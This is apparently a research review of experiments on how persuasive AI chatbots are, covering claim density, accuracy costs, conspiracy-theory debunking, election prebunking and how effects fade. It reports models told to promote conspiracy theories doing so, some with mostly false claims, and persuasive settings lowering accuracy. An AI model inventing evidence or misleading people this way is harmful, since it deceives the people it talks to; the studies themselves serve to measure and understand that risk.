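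Chatbots were more persuasive when their prompts led them to make more claims. Across the eight prompts, the correlation was 0.77, and each extra claim went with about 0.30 more points of persuasion. Because there were only eight prompts, the correlation's interval is wide, from 0.09 to 0.99. Across all experimental conditions, claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion, and for 75% among company models.

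The number of claims doesn't explain every gain, though. With the reward model, open models made 1.15 more claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would add about a third of a point. The actual gain was 2.3 points, so most of it must have come from something else, perhaps better-chosen claims or better replies to objections.

The pattern also appeared in the 2026 contest between AI and human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the average number of claims per conversation predicted 89% of the variation in persuasion across 13 groups of humans and AI models. Once they accounted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference between human and AI persuaders. They suggest that each claim may add a little, that more claims may raise the chance that one appeals to the listener, or that people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong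 case. The first two explanations fit the finding that voters respond most to information they haven't heard, while the third would mean that the number of claims can persuade people even when their content doesn't.

### Slowing the AI down

In 2026 the researchers tested this explanation on new participants by making the AI write as slowly and briefly as the elite debaters. They delayed its replies by about 92 seconds and told it to write about 50 words per message, instead of its usual 300 or so.

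Models don't follow word limits exactly, so the researchers adjusted the requested length each day. For example, if a model had averaged 60 words over the first half of the conversations and the target was 50, they would ask for 40 in the second half. The final average was 55 words.

The slowed AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect fell by 4.2 points. That left it level with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The conversations had about as many turns as before (6.4 against 6.5), so participants leaving early doesn't explain the smaller effect.

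Participants also rated the slowed AI about 12 points lower on a 0–100 scale for the strength of its arguments and for how much they learned from it. They rated it 6 or 7 points lower for how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed talking to it, but found it more human.

This is the best evidence that AI is more persuasive than people in text because it can write more in a short time. It is weaker evidence that claims, rather than words or speed, make the text persuasive, because the researchers reduced all three together. They point out that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, but nobody had randomly varied the two separately.

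The coaching results cast doubt on the idea that claim density alone explains persuasiveness. After studying the AI that had beaten them, the debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of four or five. The slowed AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Humans probably make up for some of the missing facts in other ways, or choose the few they use more carefully.

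### When asking for facts backfires

Since 2025, newer models have not responded to the information prompt in the same way. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* compared Hackenburg and colleagues' information prompt with giving models no advice on how to persuade. Overall, the two worked equally well in both August and November 2025. The table gives each model's effect as the percentage-point change in the share of people who agreed with the chatbot's side, averaged over the two policies.

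| Model | No advice | Information prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, August | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, August | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| Grok 4, August | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4.1, August | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, November | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3, November | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4, November | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5, November | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |

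The researchers conclude that the information prompt helps Claude and Grok and hurts GPT. The harm to GPT is better established. The August estimates each have a standard error of about 1 point, so GPT-4.1's loss is unlikely to be chance, but the gains for Claude and Grok could be. The November estimates are less precise, though they also show a large loss for GPT-5. Without advice, GPT-5 was as persuasive as Claude at its best.

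To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Conversations with more named sources, evidence and numbers didn't change opinions more. Opinions tended to change more in conversations with more calls to action, such as asking the participant to contact a representative or sign a petition, which GPT-5 made unusually often when it had no advice. They tended to change less when the chatbot argued against the participant or admitted uncertainty more. These are correlations, and the calls to action may be a result of persuasion rather than a cause, because a chatbot is more likely to suggest signing a petition to someone who already seems convinced.

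These findings don't directly contradict the earlier ones on claim density, because they rest on ratings of how prominent sources and numbers were in a conversation, not on counts of checkable claims. A chatbot can make many claims without citing anything. The newer models also wrote more than 600 words per conversation in August and more than 750 in November, so they may have been supplying plenty of facts without being prompted. The benchmark also covered two familiar American policies, on which new facts are harder to find than on 707 British ones. The safest conclusion is that supplying more information made the models of 2024 and early 2025 more persuasive, and that a prompt that worked on one model can make another less persuasive.

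The changes companies make to their models may therefore matter more than any fixed method of persuasion. The 2026 contest used the information prompt for every model on policy issues, so its results don't show whether OpenAI's models would have done better without it.

### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web access rate the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100. The claims averaged 77, and 81% scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. The model's ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of the professional fact-checkers.

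The settings that made chatbots more persuasive usually made them less accurate. With the information prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. The same prompt lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer post-training that made GPT-4o 3.5 points more persuasive reduced its share of accurate claims by 12.5 percentage points. The reward model reduced open models' accuracy by only about 2 percentage points.

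The most persuasive combinations produced nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one on average. They produced more claims (22.5 versus 5.6), and a larger share were inaccurate (30% versus 16%).

False claims don't seem to persuade people more than true ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one of Meta's models to use made-up information, it was slightly less persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, though the difference could be due to chance. The test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the experiments, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. In Anthropic's 2024 experiment with single texts, the prompt that allowed made-up information worked best, which suggests the opposite. However, that experiment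 had only a weak control group and didn't compare texts with equal numbers of claims.

More likely, a model asked for a great many facts runs out of ones it knows well and starts to get them wrong. If so, a chatbot that could look up reliable information might be just as persuasive without the errors. The 2026 results offer some support for this, since some models in that contest were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate.

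Listeners put little pressure on persuaders to be accurate. In the 2026 conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Whoever builds or runs a persuasive chatbot therefore has more control over its honesty than the people who talk to it.

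### Whether the gains have a ceiling

To test how persuasive the known methods could be in combination, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a statistical program to predict which combinations of model, prompt, training and personalisation would persuade most. In the 500 conversations with the highest predictions, the actual effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who started out opposed, it was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2. An average over only 500 conversations is probably uncertain by a point or two either way.

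Combining everything made chatbots about 1.7 times as persuasive as average. Adding the same 6.5 points through model size alone would take about 12,000 times as much computation. But in the formula for population shift, making a chatbot 1.7 times as persuasive has no more effect than reaching 1.7 times as many people.

Facts also seem to bring diminishing returns. At 0.30 points per claim, the slowed AI should have lost about 7.5 points when it made 25 fewer claims, but it lost 4.2. On the 2026 pattern, in which each doubling of the number of claims adds about the same number of points, gaining another 4 points would take roughly 115 claims in a 14-minute conversation, or eight a minute. Few people could follow that many, let alone weigh them, so reading speed may limit a chatbot that persuades through volume sooner than its ability to write does.

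Hackenburg and colleagues mention other limits. It is unclear how long companies can keep increasing the computation they use, and some psychologists argue that people naturally resist persuasion, however good the persuader. The 0–100 scale also limits how much change can be measured, because someone who starts at 80 can move up by at most 20 points.

The maximum may be higher than 16 points. The reward model chose only among replies written under one prompt, and choosing across prompts would give it a more varied set. The researchers also couldn't retrain the most capable models on persuasive conversations, because the companies keep them closed. A company could go further with its own model.

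Newer models have so far brought modest gains. In the 2026 contest, AI models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 moved opinion by about 13.9 points, compared with 10.6 for chatbots with the information prompt in 2025. Some of that difference may have come from longer conversations and from the topics, which elite debaters had picked. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive model, so newer models may still be improving, but its lead could also be due to its maker rather than its age. In the benchmark of American policies, the chatbots of August 2025 barely outdid the older Claude model that Chen and colleagues had tested. General ability has grown much faster over the same period than measured persuasiveness, as one would expect if the remaining limits lie mostly with the people being persuaded.

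## How conversations with AI reduce or increase conspiracy beliefs

A chatbot that persuades mainly by supplying facts should be good at changing beliefs that depend on false claims. Conspiracy theories, which explain an event as the secret work of powerful people, are an obvious test. Psychologists have often treated them as the standard example of beliefs that evidence can't change, reasoning that people hold them to satisfy a need to feel certain, in control or unusual.

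Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts at correction had failed because they were too general. Committed believers often know a great deal about their theory, and two people may believe the same theory for different reasons. A general rebuttal addresses few of these, but a language model can respond to the reasons a person gives.

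### The 2024 experiments

For the first experiment, in January 2024, the researchers recruited Americans to match the census by age, gender, race and ethnicity. The procedure had four steps:

1. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them.
2. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), with 50 meaning uncertain.
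3. The researchers randomly assigned 60% of participants to a chat in which GPT-4 Turbo, which had their reasons and rating in its instructions, argued against the theory. The other 40% chatted with it about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs.
4. After three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average, everyone rated the same sentence again.

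All participants knew they were talking to an AI. The analysis covered 774 people who had named a genuine conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or more. Their theories included the Illuminati, the origins of COVID-19 and fraud in the 2020 presidential election.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group (interval 13.8 to 19.7). In relative terms, belief dropped by 21% after the debunking chats and by 1% after the neutral ones. The effect was 12.3 points in a second, larger experiment, which left out an opening list of well-known conspiracy theories in case it had encouraged people to name one. It was 11.0 points in a smaller experiment with less attentive participants from the survey company Lucid.

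After the debunking chats in the first experiment, 27.4% of believers doubted their theory, rating it below 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The percentages imply that the average participant started a little above 80 and ended at around 65, still closer to "probably true" than to "uncertain". In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, called the work an important step but doubted that it overturned the psychological explanations for conspiracy beliefs, because the needs that attract people to such theories remain.

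The researchers contacted the participants in the first experiment again after 10 days and two months. Belief in the conspiracy theories had not measurably returned by either date. At two months it differed from the level right after the chat by 0.03 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 2.3. About 14% of participants didn't complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had gone back to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. Political persuasion usually fades much faster.

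The chats also reduced belief in theories they didn't cover. Participants in the first experiment rated 15 other conspiracy theories before and after the conversation. Average belief in these fell by 3.1 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.6 points in the control group. For theories that a participant had believed at the start, belief fell by 9.4 points in the debunking group and 3.3 in the control group, and a gap of 5.3 points between the groups remained two months later.

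The effect was smaller among people for whom the theory was extremely important to their view of the world, at 5.8 points (interval 0.3 to 11.4). Belief in fraud in the 2020 election, a theory with obvious partisan appeal, fell by 10.6 points.

The model seems to have relied on accurate claims rather than simply talking people out of whatever they believed. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 of its claims as true and the other as misleading. There is weaker evidence from the roughly 1% of participants who named conspiracies that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments, and whose belief did not measurably fall.

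### Errors in the published data

In 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the manuscript's rules for excluding participants did not match those in the analysis code, and a code-merging error had added stray rows to the public data. The researchers sent the journal a corrected analysis and said that its results matched the original ones in direction, statistical significance and approximate size.

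The corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, updated in September 2026, has 748 participants in the first study and 1,346 in the second, about 4% fewer in total than the original 2,190. Its abstract still describes a drop of about 20% that lasted two months. The exact figures given above come from the original article and may therefore change a little.

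Replications are better evidence than the researchers' own assurances. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). A team in the Netherlands and Germany also found the effect, though smaller, with a different subject.

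### Evidence, conversation and the AI label

In *Just the facts*, the same three researchers tested eight versions of the debunking chat on 1,297 participants, changing one feature at a time to find out which ones mattered. The chat still reduced conspiracy beliefs when the researchers told people that the AI was trying to change their minds, when they asked people to debate it, when the AI offered information without trying to persuade, and when it kept its answers short. The effect disappeared only when the researchers told the AI to persuade without presenting any counterevidence.

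This is strong evidence that the facts are necessary, but weaker evidence that nothing else matters, because each of the eight versions had only about 160 people, too few to detect a difference of two or three points. Slower, briefer replies made the chatbots less persuasive in the British policy experiments, so short answers may also be less persuasive here, by an amount this experiment was too small to measure.

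A method that relies on facts should work less well when few facts are available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants who suspected a conspiracy either discussed it with a model, read a list of the known facts, or chatted about something unrelated.

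Compared with the unrelated chat, the debunking chat lowered belief by 7.0 points after the Trump shooting and 7.5 after the Kirk killing. The lists of facts lowered it by only about 1 point. When almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, the model relied less on evidence and more on asking questions and explaining why an unanswered question doesn't prove a plot. The debunking chat's effects were roughly half the size of those reported in 2024, which is consistent with evidence causing much of the reduction in belief, though the samples and the questions also differed.

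The results one to two months later were mixed. After a gunman was found on Trump's property in September 2024, people who had the earlier debunking chat had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the new incident would stay hidden. But the chats about Kirk had no measurable effect on beliefs about a later attack on a Mormon church in Michigan (−0.5 points, interval −3.3 to 2.4). General belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower than in the control groups, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

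*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports that after GPT-4o tried to debunk the beliefs of 955 people, conspiracy beliefs fell by 10 points on average, and other beliefs that most experts reject, such as pseudoscientific claims, fell by 5. Some participants were told they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, but this made no measurable difference. In the expert group, 45% later described the expert in words that showed they thought it was human, and 21% suspected an AI. The result therefore doesn't support the idea that people accept a correction more easily from a machine because it has no party and cannot embarrass them. The study measured changes from before to after the chat and had no neutral conversation for comparison, but in the 2024 experiments neutral chats barely changed belief.

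In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found a different result for conspiracy theories about COVID-19. They expected the AI label to make the chatbot more persuasive, but the label made it less persuasive. Compared with the control group, belief fell by 7.9 points more when participants knew they were debating an AI, and by 13.8 points more when they thought their partner was a student, a journalist or a social worker in training. Participants also saw the supposed human as more neutral than the labelled AI.

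Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on health, or had become warier of it in general by the time of their study. The gap may also be partly an artefact of excluding 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. These people may have been harder to persuade, although they started with similar levels of belief. Either way, neither experiment supports the idea that chatbots persuade conspiracy believers because they are machines.

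### Persuading people to believe a conspiracy

If facts persuade because people can't check them during a chat, invented facts might work just as well. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. They chose unsure people because existing believers and sceptics differ in too many other ways for a fair comparison. An earlier version from January 2026, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, reported three of the four experiments.

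In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. The model raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against, and the difference in size between the two effects was well within chance. The standard GPT-4o had about the same effects in the second experiment. When told to promote the theory, it did so in 97% of conversations, so OpenAI's safeguards did not prevent it from raising belief.

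| Model and instruction | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The figures are changes in average belief on a 0–100 scale from before to after the chat. This study also had no neutral conversation for comparison, but similar shifts in opposite directions can't come just from people's answers drifting when they are asked twice.

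The third row shows the effect of telling GPT-4o to argue only with accurate and truthful claims. In conversations promoting a theory, the share of its claims that were clearly false fell from 23% to 6%. Its ability to promote theories dropped by nearly two-thirds, but its ability to debunk them hardly changed.

Part of that drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed. Often it started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as the standard model's. A model can therefore mislead people without saying anything false, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, and fact-checkers would have trouble objecting.

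In the fourth experiment, the researchers tested newer models and gave them permission to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations and more often argued against it, so belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince. The other three models nearly always complied, and 41% of Claude's claims for the theories, 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's were false. GPT-5.2's results show that a company can build a capable model that resists being used to promote conspiracy theories, though the companies behind the other three had not done so.

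The average effects don't show that promoting a theory made many people slightly more confident in it, while debunking led a smaller number to drop it almost entirely. In the first experiment, 16% of people in the debunking group shifted by 40 points or more, compared with 7% in the group that heard arguments for the theory.

A correction also reversed the increase in belief. After the chat, the researchers told participants in the promotion group that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation went through the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. People misled by a hostile chatbot would rarely get a correction like this one, which came within minutes and from the people responsible for the deception.

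Debunking and promotion differed more in their effect on participants' willingness to spread the theories than in their effect on belief. In the fourth experiment, people wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the chat and said how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22. When Claude and Grok promoted the theory, each increased the proportion who would post in favour by about 9 points, but neither increase was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they repeat in public than about what they privately suspect, though nobody in this experiment posted anything.

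### Election rumours

Conspiracy theories about elections are the closest to ordinary politics, and the evidence on them is the most mixed. In the Caltech-led study *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on 5,432 registered American voters in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. They tested prebunking, or rebutting a false claim before people encounter it. Some participants read an article written by GPT-4o or talked to a chatbot that gave the same information. The control group got AI material on other subjects, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read published articles containing rumours, for example that non-citizens had voted in large enough numbers to swing Arizona.

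After exposure to the rumours, the control group agreed with them more, by about 2 points on a 0–100 scale (converted from the study's 0–10 scale), and the prebunked group agreed slightly less. The groups differed by 3.2 points immediately and by 2.0 points about a week or two later, after the election. Prebunking also lowered belief in rumours it hadn't mentioned, by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 at the follow-up.

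Reading the prebunking material raised confidence that votes nationally would be counted accurately by 1.6 points. After the election the gain was 0.8 points, but that estimate is so imprecise that the effect could easily have vanished or might have lasted in full. Linegar and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the "winner effect", the jump in trust among supporters of the winning side. Republicans became far more confident in the count once Trump had won, whether or not they had read the material, so the group with the most to gain from it no longer needed it.

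| Subject | Participants | Drop in belief against the control group (points, 0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of the participant's choice, first 2024 experiment | Believers | 16.8 |
| Theory of the participant's choice, second 2024 experiment | Believers | 12.3 |
| COVID-19, partner labelled as AI | Believers | 7.9 |
| COVID-19, partner labelled as human | Believers | 13.8 |
| Shooting of Donald Trump | Believers | 7.0 |
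| Killing of Charlie Kirk | Believers | 7.5 |
| 2024 election rumours | Registered voters, whatever they believed | 3.2 |

Much of the gap between the last row and the others comes from the study design. Linegar and colleagues included people who already rejected the rumours, and Democrats started at about 25 points, so their belief had little room to fall. The prebunking material addressed fixed rumours, not each person's reasons for believing them. The average also includes people who barely looked at the material, and the effects were larger among those who engaged with it.

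The chatbot reduced belief in the rumours about as much as the article did. In the experiments after the Trump and Kirk shootings, a conversation did much better than a list of facts, but those conversations dealt with each participant's own theory, while Linegar and colleagues deliberately gave both groups the same content. Only 624 people read the article, too few to detect a small difference. Conversation probably helps mostly by letting the AI find out what a person believes and why.

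Other research on elections has mixed results. *Dialogues on Democracy* reports that AI conversations tailored to people's beliefs reduced election denial in two experiments on 1,802 Republicans who had endorsed claims of fraud. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports that Republicans' trust in elections rose by 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations, and that the gains were still present two weeks later, after the 2024 vote. But in *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud*, a University of Maryland study, participants held the same views after talking with an AI as before. The study concludes that brief rebuttals rarely change beliefs tied to distrust or party identity. However, its model strayed from its instructions and made unsupported claims, which may partly explain the result.

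### Why the effects can be large when campaigns' effects are not

These results are compatible with campaign contact changing almost no votes in a general election. A vote depends on party, the economy, the candidates' characters and much else, so a voter can accept a new fact and still have plenty of reasons to vote as before. A debunking chat tries to change confidence in a single claim. Someone who thinks the moon landing was faked because the flag seems to wave has less reason to think so after learning why it moved.

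Conspiracy believers have also probably heard the theory far more often than a good answer to it. One participant in 2024 told the AI that its reply was "the very first time I have gotten a response that made real, logical, sense". That is only one person's comment, but it is consistent with the importance of prior knowledge in human campaigns. If the rebuttals were new to participants, that would also explain why the effect disappears when the AI offers no counterevidence. Nobody has tested this directly by asking participants beforehand which rebuttals they had already heard.

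New information can't be the whole explanation for how much the AI changed beliefs. In the first two experiments on promoting conspiracies, participants reported getting more new information from the AI arguing for the theory than from the AI arguing against it, yet the two changed belief by similar amounts.

Most of these theories also have no organised campaign behind them to win participants back, which may be part of the reason the effect lasted two months. In an election, by contrast, each side answers the other. The promotion experiments suggest how large the effect of an answer can be, since one further conversation correcting the first more than erased a 13.6-point gain.

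Opponents can also try to discredit the AI itself. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who first read a strong warning that the AI was politically biased found it less persuasive, by 0.31 standard deviations, and were less willing to repeat the exercise. A party that benefits from a conspiracy theory would have a strong reason to issue such warnings if its supporters were losing faith in the theory.

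The participants were more willing to take part than most believers would be. In 2024 they had to pass a writing test first. Boissin and colleagues recruited 8,274 people, of whom 1,997 finished the study. Costello and colleagues doubt that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a debunking chatbot, and their samples did not include people active in conspiracy groups.

None of these experiments measured votes, and their results on outcomes other than belief give little reason to expect votes to change. In the 2024 study, people became more willing to unfollow or argue with believers in the theory, but their intention to join protests supporting it, which was already low, did not measurably change. In the Kirk experiment, the debunking chats had no effect on support for political violence, which was also already low. A Republican who stops believing that the 2020 election was stolen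 may still prefer Republican policies and judges.

The experiment that comes closest to measuring values is about prejudice. In Rand's *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism*, 1,224 American adults who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory talked either to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tried to debunk it, or to one of two controls. The debunking reduced belief in the theory, and people who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews became more favourable. Such believers are a minority, and ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, reports that people in the initial sample most commonly endorsed no antisemitic theories.

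The change in feeling matters more than its size suggests, because it means that correcting a fact can affect how someone sees a whole group. Their values may not have changed, though. A person who dislikes a group because of a false accusation can stop disliking it when they no longer believe the accusation, and still have the same ideas about what deserves dislike.

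## How fast the effects fade and whether they add up

Two months after a chatbot had argued participants out of a conspiracy theory, their belief in it had not measurably returned. Effects on opinions about policies and candidates fade faster. Depending on the study and the measure, between a third and a little over half of the immediate effect remains after about a month. In a follow-up after a median of ten months, about a seventh remained. Accounting for this fading considerably lowers the population shift that the formula gives. If a conversation moves opinion by 13 points on a 0–100 scale and a seventh of that remains ten months later, the remaining shift is about 2 points.

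### What is left after one month and after ten

To measure how much of an effect lasts, researchers invite participants back, ask the same questions without another conversation, and compare the answers with the control group's again. The table shows these results for policies and candidates. All effects are in points on a 0–100 scale. Chen and colleagues used a five-point scale, so their results are converted at 25 points per step.

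| Study and persuader | Subject | Time since | Effect at once | Effect later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, two opposing chatbots | US presidential candidates | One month | 2.9 | about 1 | about a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, chatbot, first round | British policies | One month | 8.8 | 3.2 | 36% |
| The same study, chatbot, second round | British policies | One month | 9.0 | 3.8 | 42% |
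| The same study, written AI message | British policies | One month | 6.1 | 3.0 | 50% |
| Chen and colleagues, chatbot | Benefits for undocumented immigrants | Five weeks | 9.1 | 5.2 | 57% |
| The same study, teacher's film | Benefits for undocumented immigrants | Five weeks | 8.7 | 4.9 | 56% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, AI | British policies | Ten months (median) | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
| The same study, human persuaders | British policies | Ten months (median) | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |

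The first row shows the gap between people who talked to the pro-Trump bot and those who talked to the pro-Harris bot, so each bot's lasting effect was about half a point. Vargiu and Nai, who report the one-third figure, say it answers the criticism that the original shifts were too volatile to matter. It does, but half a point is also hard to distinguish from zero.

AI persuasion seems to fade about as fast as other persuasion. In Chen and colleagues' study, a chatbot and a film of a teacher kept almost the same share of their effects over five weeks. Both argued for the same policy to people from the same pool, so this comparison is fairer than any between studies.

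The advantage of a conversation over a written text may also fade. In the British study of 2025, some participants read a 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of chatting with it. Immediately afterwards, the conversation had moved opinion by 2.9 points more than the text, and a later experiment with GPT-4.5 found a similar lead of 3.6 points. A month after the GPT-4o experiment, the conversation's effect was 3.2 points and the text's was 3.0. The standard errors of these estimates are 0.5 and 0.8 points, so the conversation may still have been a point or more ahead, but its lead had shrunk by more than chance would easily explain. If that result holds up, nine minutes of conversation has little more effect on opinion a month later than a page of text, provided people read the text.

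In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote to everyone who had talked to an AI or a human persuader in their contest. In the three studies of opinion, 2,782 people again rated the policies they had discussed. Most had their conversations about ten months earlier, but those in the study with professional canvassers had theirs about five months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect was 0.4 points (interval −1.1 to 1.9), so it may have vanished. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger than the humans' (interval 0.5 to 2.4).

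The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, meaning they published no plan for it in advance. They did reuse the statistical models they had registered for the original studies, which left them less room to choose a flattering method. Still, the lower end of the AI's interval is close to zero, and a single result needs repeating before anyone bases a forecast on it.

By the point estimates, the AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans kept 5% of theirs. This doesn't show that AI persuasion lasts longer in proportion, because the humans' interval extends to 26% of their original effect. Psychologists have found that people hold less firmly to opinions they changed without weighing the arguments carefully, and an AI that sends 300 words at a time leaves little opportunity for weighing them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that one might therefore have expected the AI's effect to fade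 faster than the humans', but it did not.

The effect on behaviour did not measurably last. In the fourth study, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity after talking to an AI or a canvasser. About four and a half months later they received another £1 and chose again, and neither kind of conversation detectably affected what they gave. The difference in donations between the AI and canvasser groups was 1.4% of the bonus, with an interval from −2.2% to 5.0%.

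### Forgetting or opposition

Persuasion can fade because people forget the arguments or because they hear opposing ones. Lin and colleagues' participants talked to the bots in late August and early September 2024, then spent the next month in the middle of a presidential campaign. The British participants of 2025 had their conversations in December and January, when no general election was under way. If opposing messages were the main cause of fading, the Americans should have lost much more of the effect, but they kept about a third of it and the British kept 36% and 42%. This is only weak evidence for forgetting, because the initial American effect was too small for the remaining share to be measured very precisely.

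Earlier research on human persuasion also finds that effects fade, though at different speeds. In Kalla and Broockman's experiments, the effect of early campaign contact was no longer detectable near the election. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) reviews other studies, including work by Hill and colleagues (2013) that found the effects of campaign advertising decayed fairly rapidly, leaving only a residue. Baum and colleagues suggest that opinions revert sooner when people are likely to come across conflicting information in everyday life. This is more likely with a candidate in an election than with most policies.

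The long doorstep conversations about prejudice, the usual example of lasting persuasion, had an effect of about 2 points after four months. The AI had a similar effect of 1.9 points after a median of ten months, although its initial effect was six times as large.

### Average opinion and the share of supporters

The share of the effect that remains also depends on how researchers measure it. Chen and colleagues asked three questions about immigrants and college costs, averaged the answers into one index, and counted how many people supported each policy. The table gives the chatbot's effect on each measure.

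| Measure | At once | After five weeks | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opinion, five-point scale | 0.363 | 0.206 | 57% |
| Support for in-state fees (percentage points) | 15.5 | 6.9 | 45% |
| Support for government help with college costs (percentage points) | 9.7 | 3.6 | 37% |
| Support for equal benefits (percentage points) | 12.0 | 5.4 | 45% |

In the paper's text, the researchers round the effect on support for in-state fees to about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 later, which would mean 38% of it remained. Those figures are closer to the average of the three questions than to the results for fees alone. On the index, more than half of the effect remained.

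Both readers would be right, because a change in opinion and a change in support can fade by different amounts. Suppose an opponent moves from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 4 ("agree") after the chat and is at 3 five weeks later. This person has kept two of the three steps, or 67% of the change in opinion, but is no longer a supporter and so has lost all of the change in support. Conversely, a person who moves from 3 to 5 and then back to 4 has lost half the change in opinion but remains a supporter. In Chen and colleagues' data, the first kind of movement probably outweighed the second, with some persuaded opponents drifting back only to neutral.

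Chance could explain part of the gap between the measures. The five-week effect on support for in-state fees has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so the true share of the initial effect that remained could be anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds. But all three questions about support show a smaller share remaining than the index does. A referendum's result depends on the number of supporters on the day, so 40% is a reasonable guess there for how much of the effect remains after a month. Average opinion is the better measure of how a population's views are changing, and for that the guess can be somewhat higher.

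### Fast at first and slow later

The simplest way to extend a one-month figure is to assume that the same share survives every month. If 40% does, an effect of 12.9 points falls to 5.2 points after one month, 2.1 after two and 0.8 after three. After ten months, about a thousandth of a point, or 0.01% of the effect, would be left. Hackenburg and colleagues measured 1.9 points then, or 14%. Even the bottom of their interval, 0.4 points, is hundreds of times the calculated value.

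The effects seem to fade quickly at first and more slowly later. At a constant rate, 82% of the effect would have to survive each month to leave 14% after ten months. That is about twice the share measured in the first month for British policies. If 40% is left after one month and 14% after ten, an average of 89% of the remaining effect survived each month in between.

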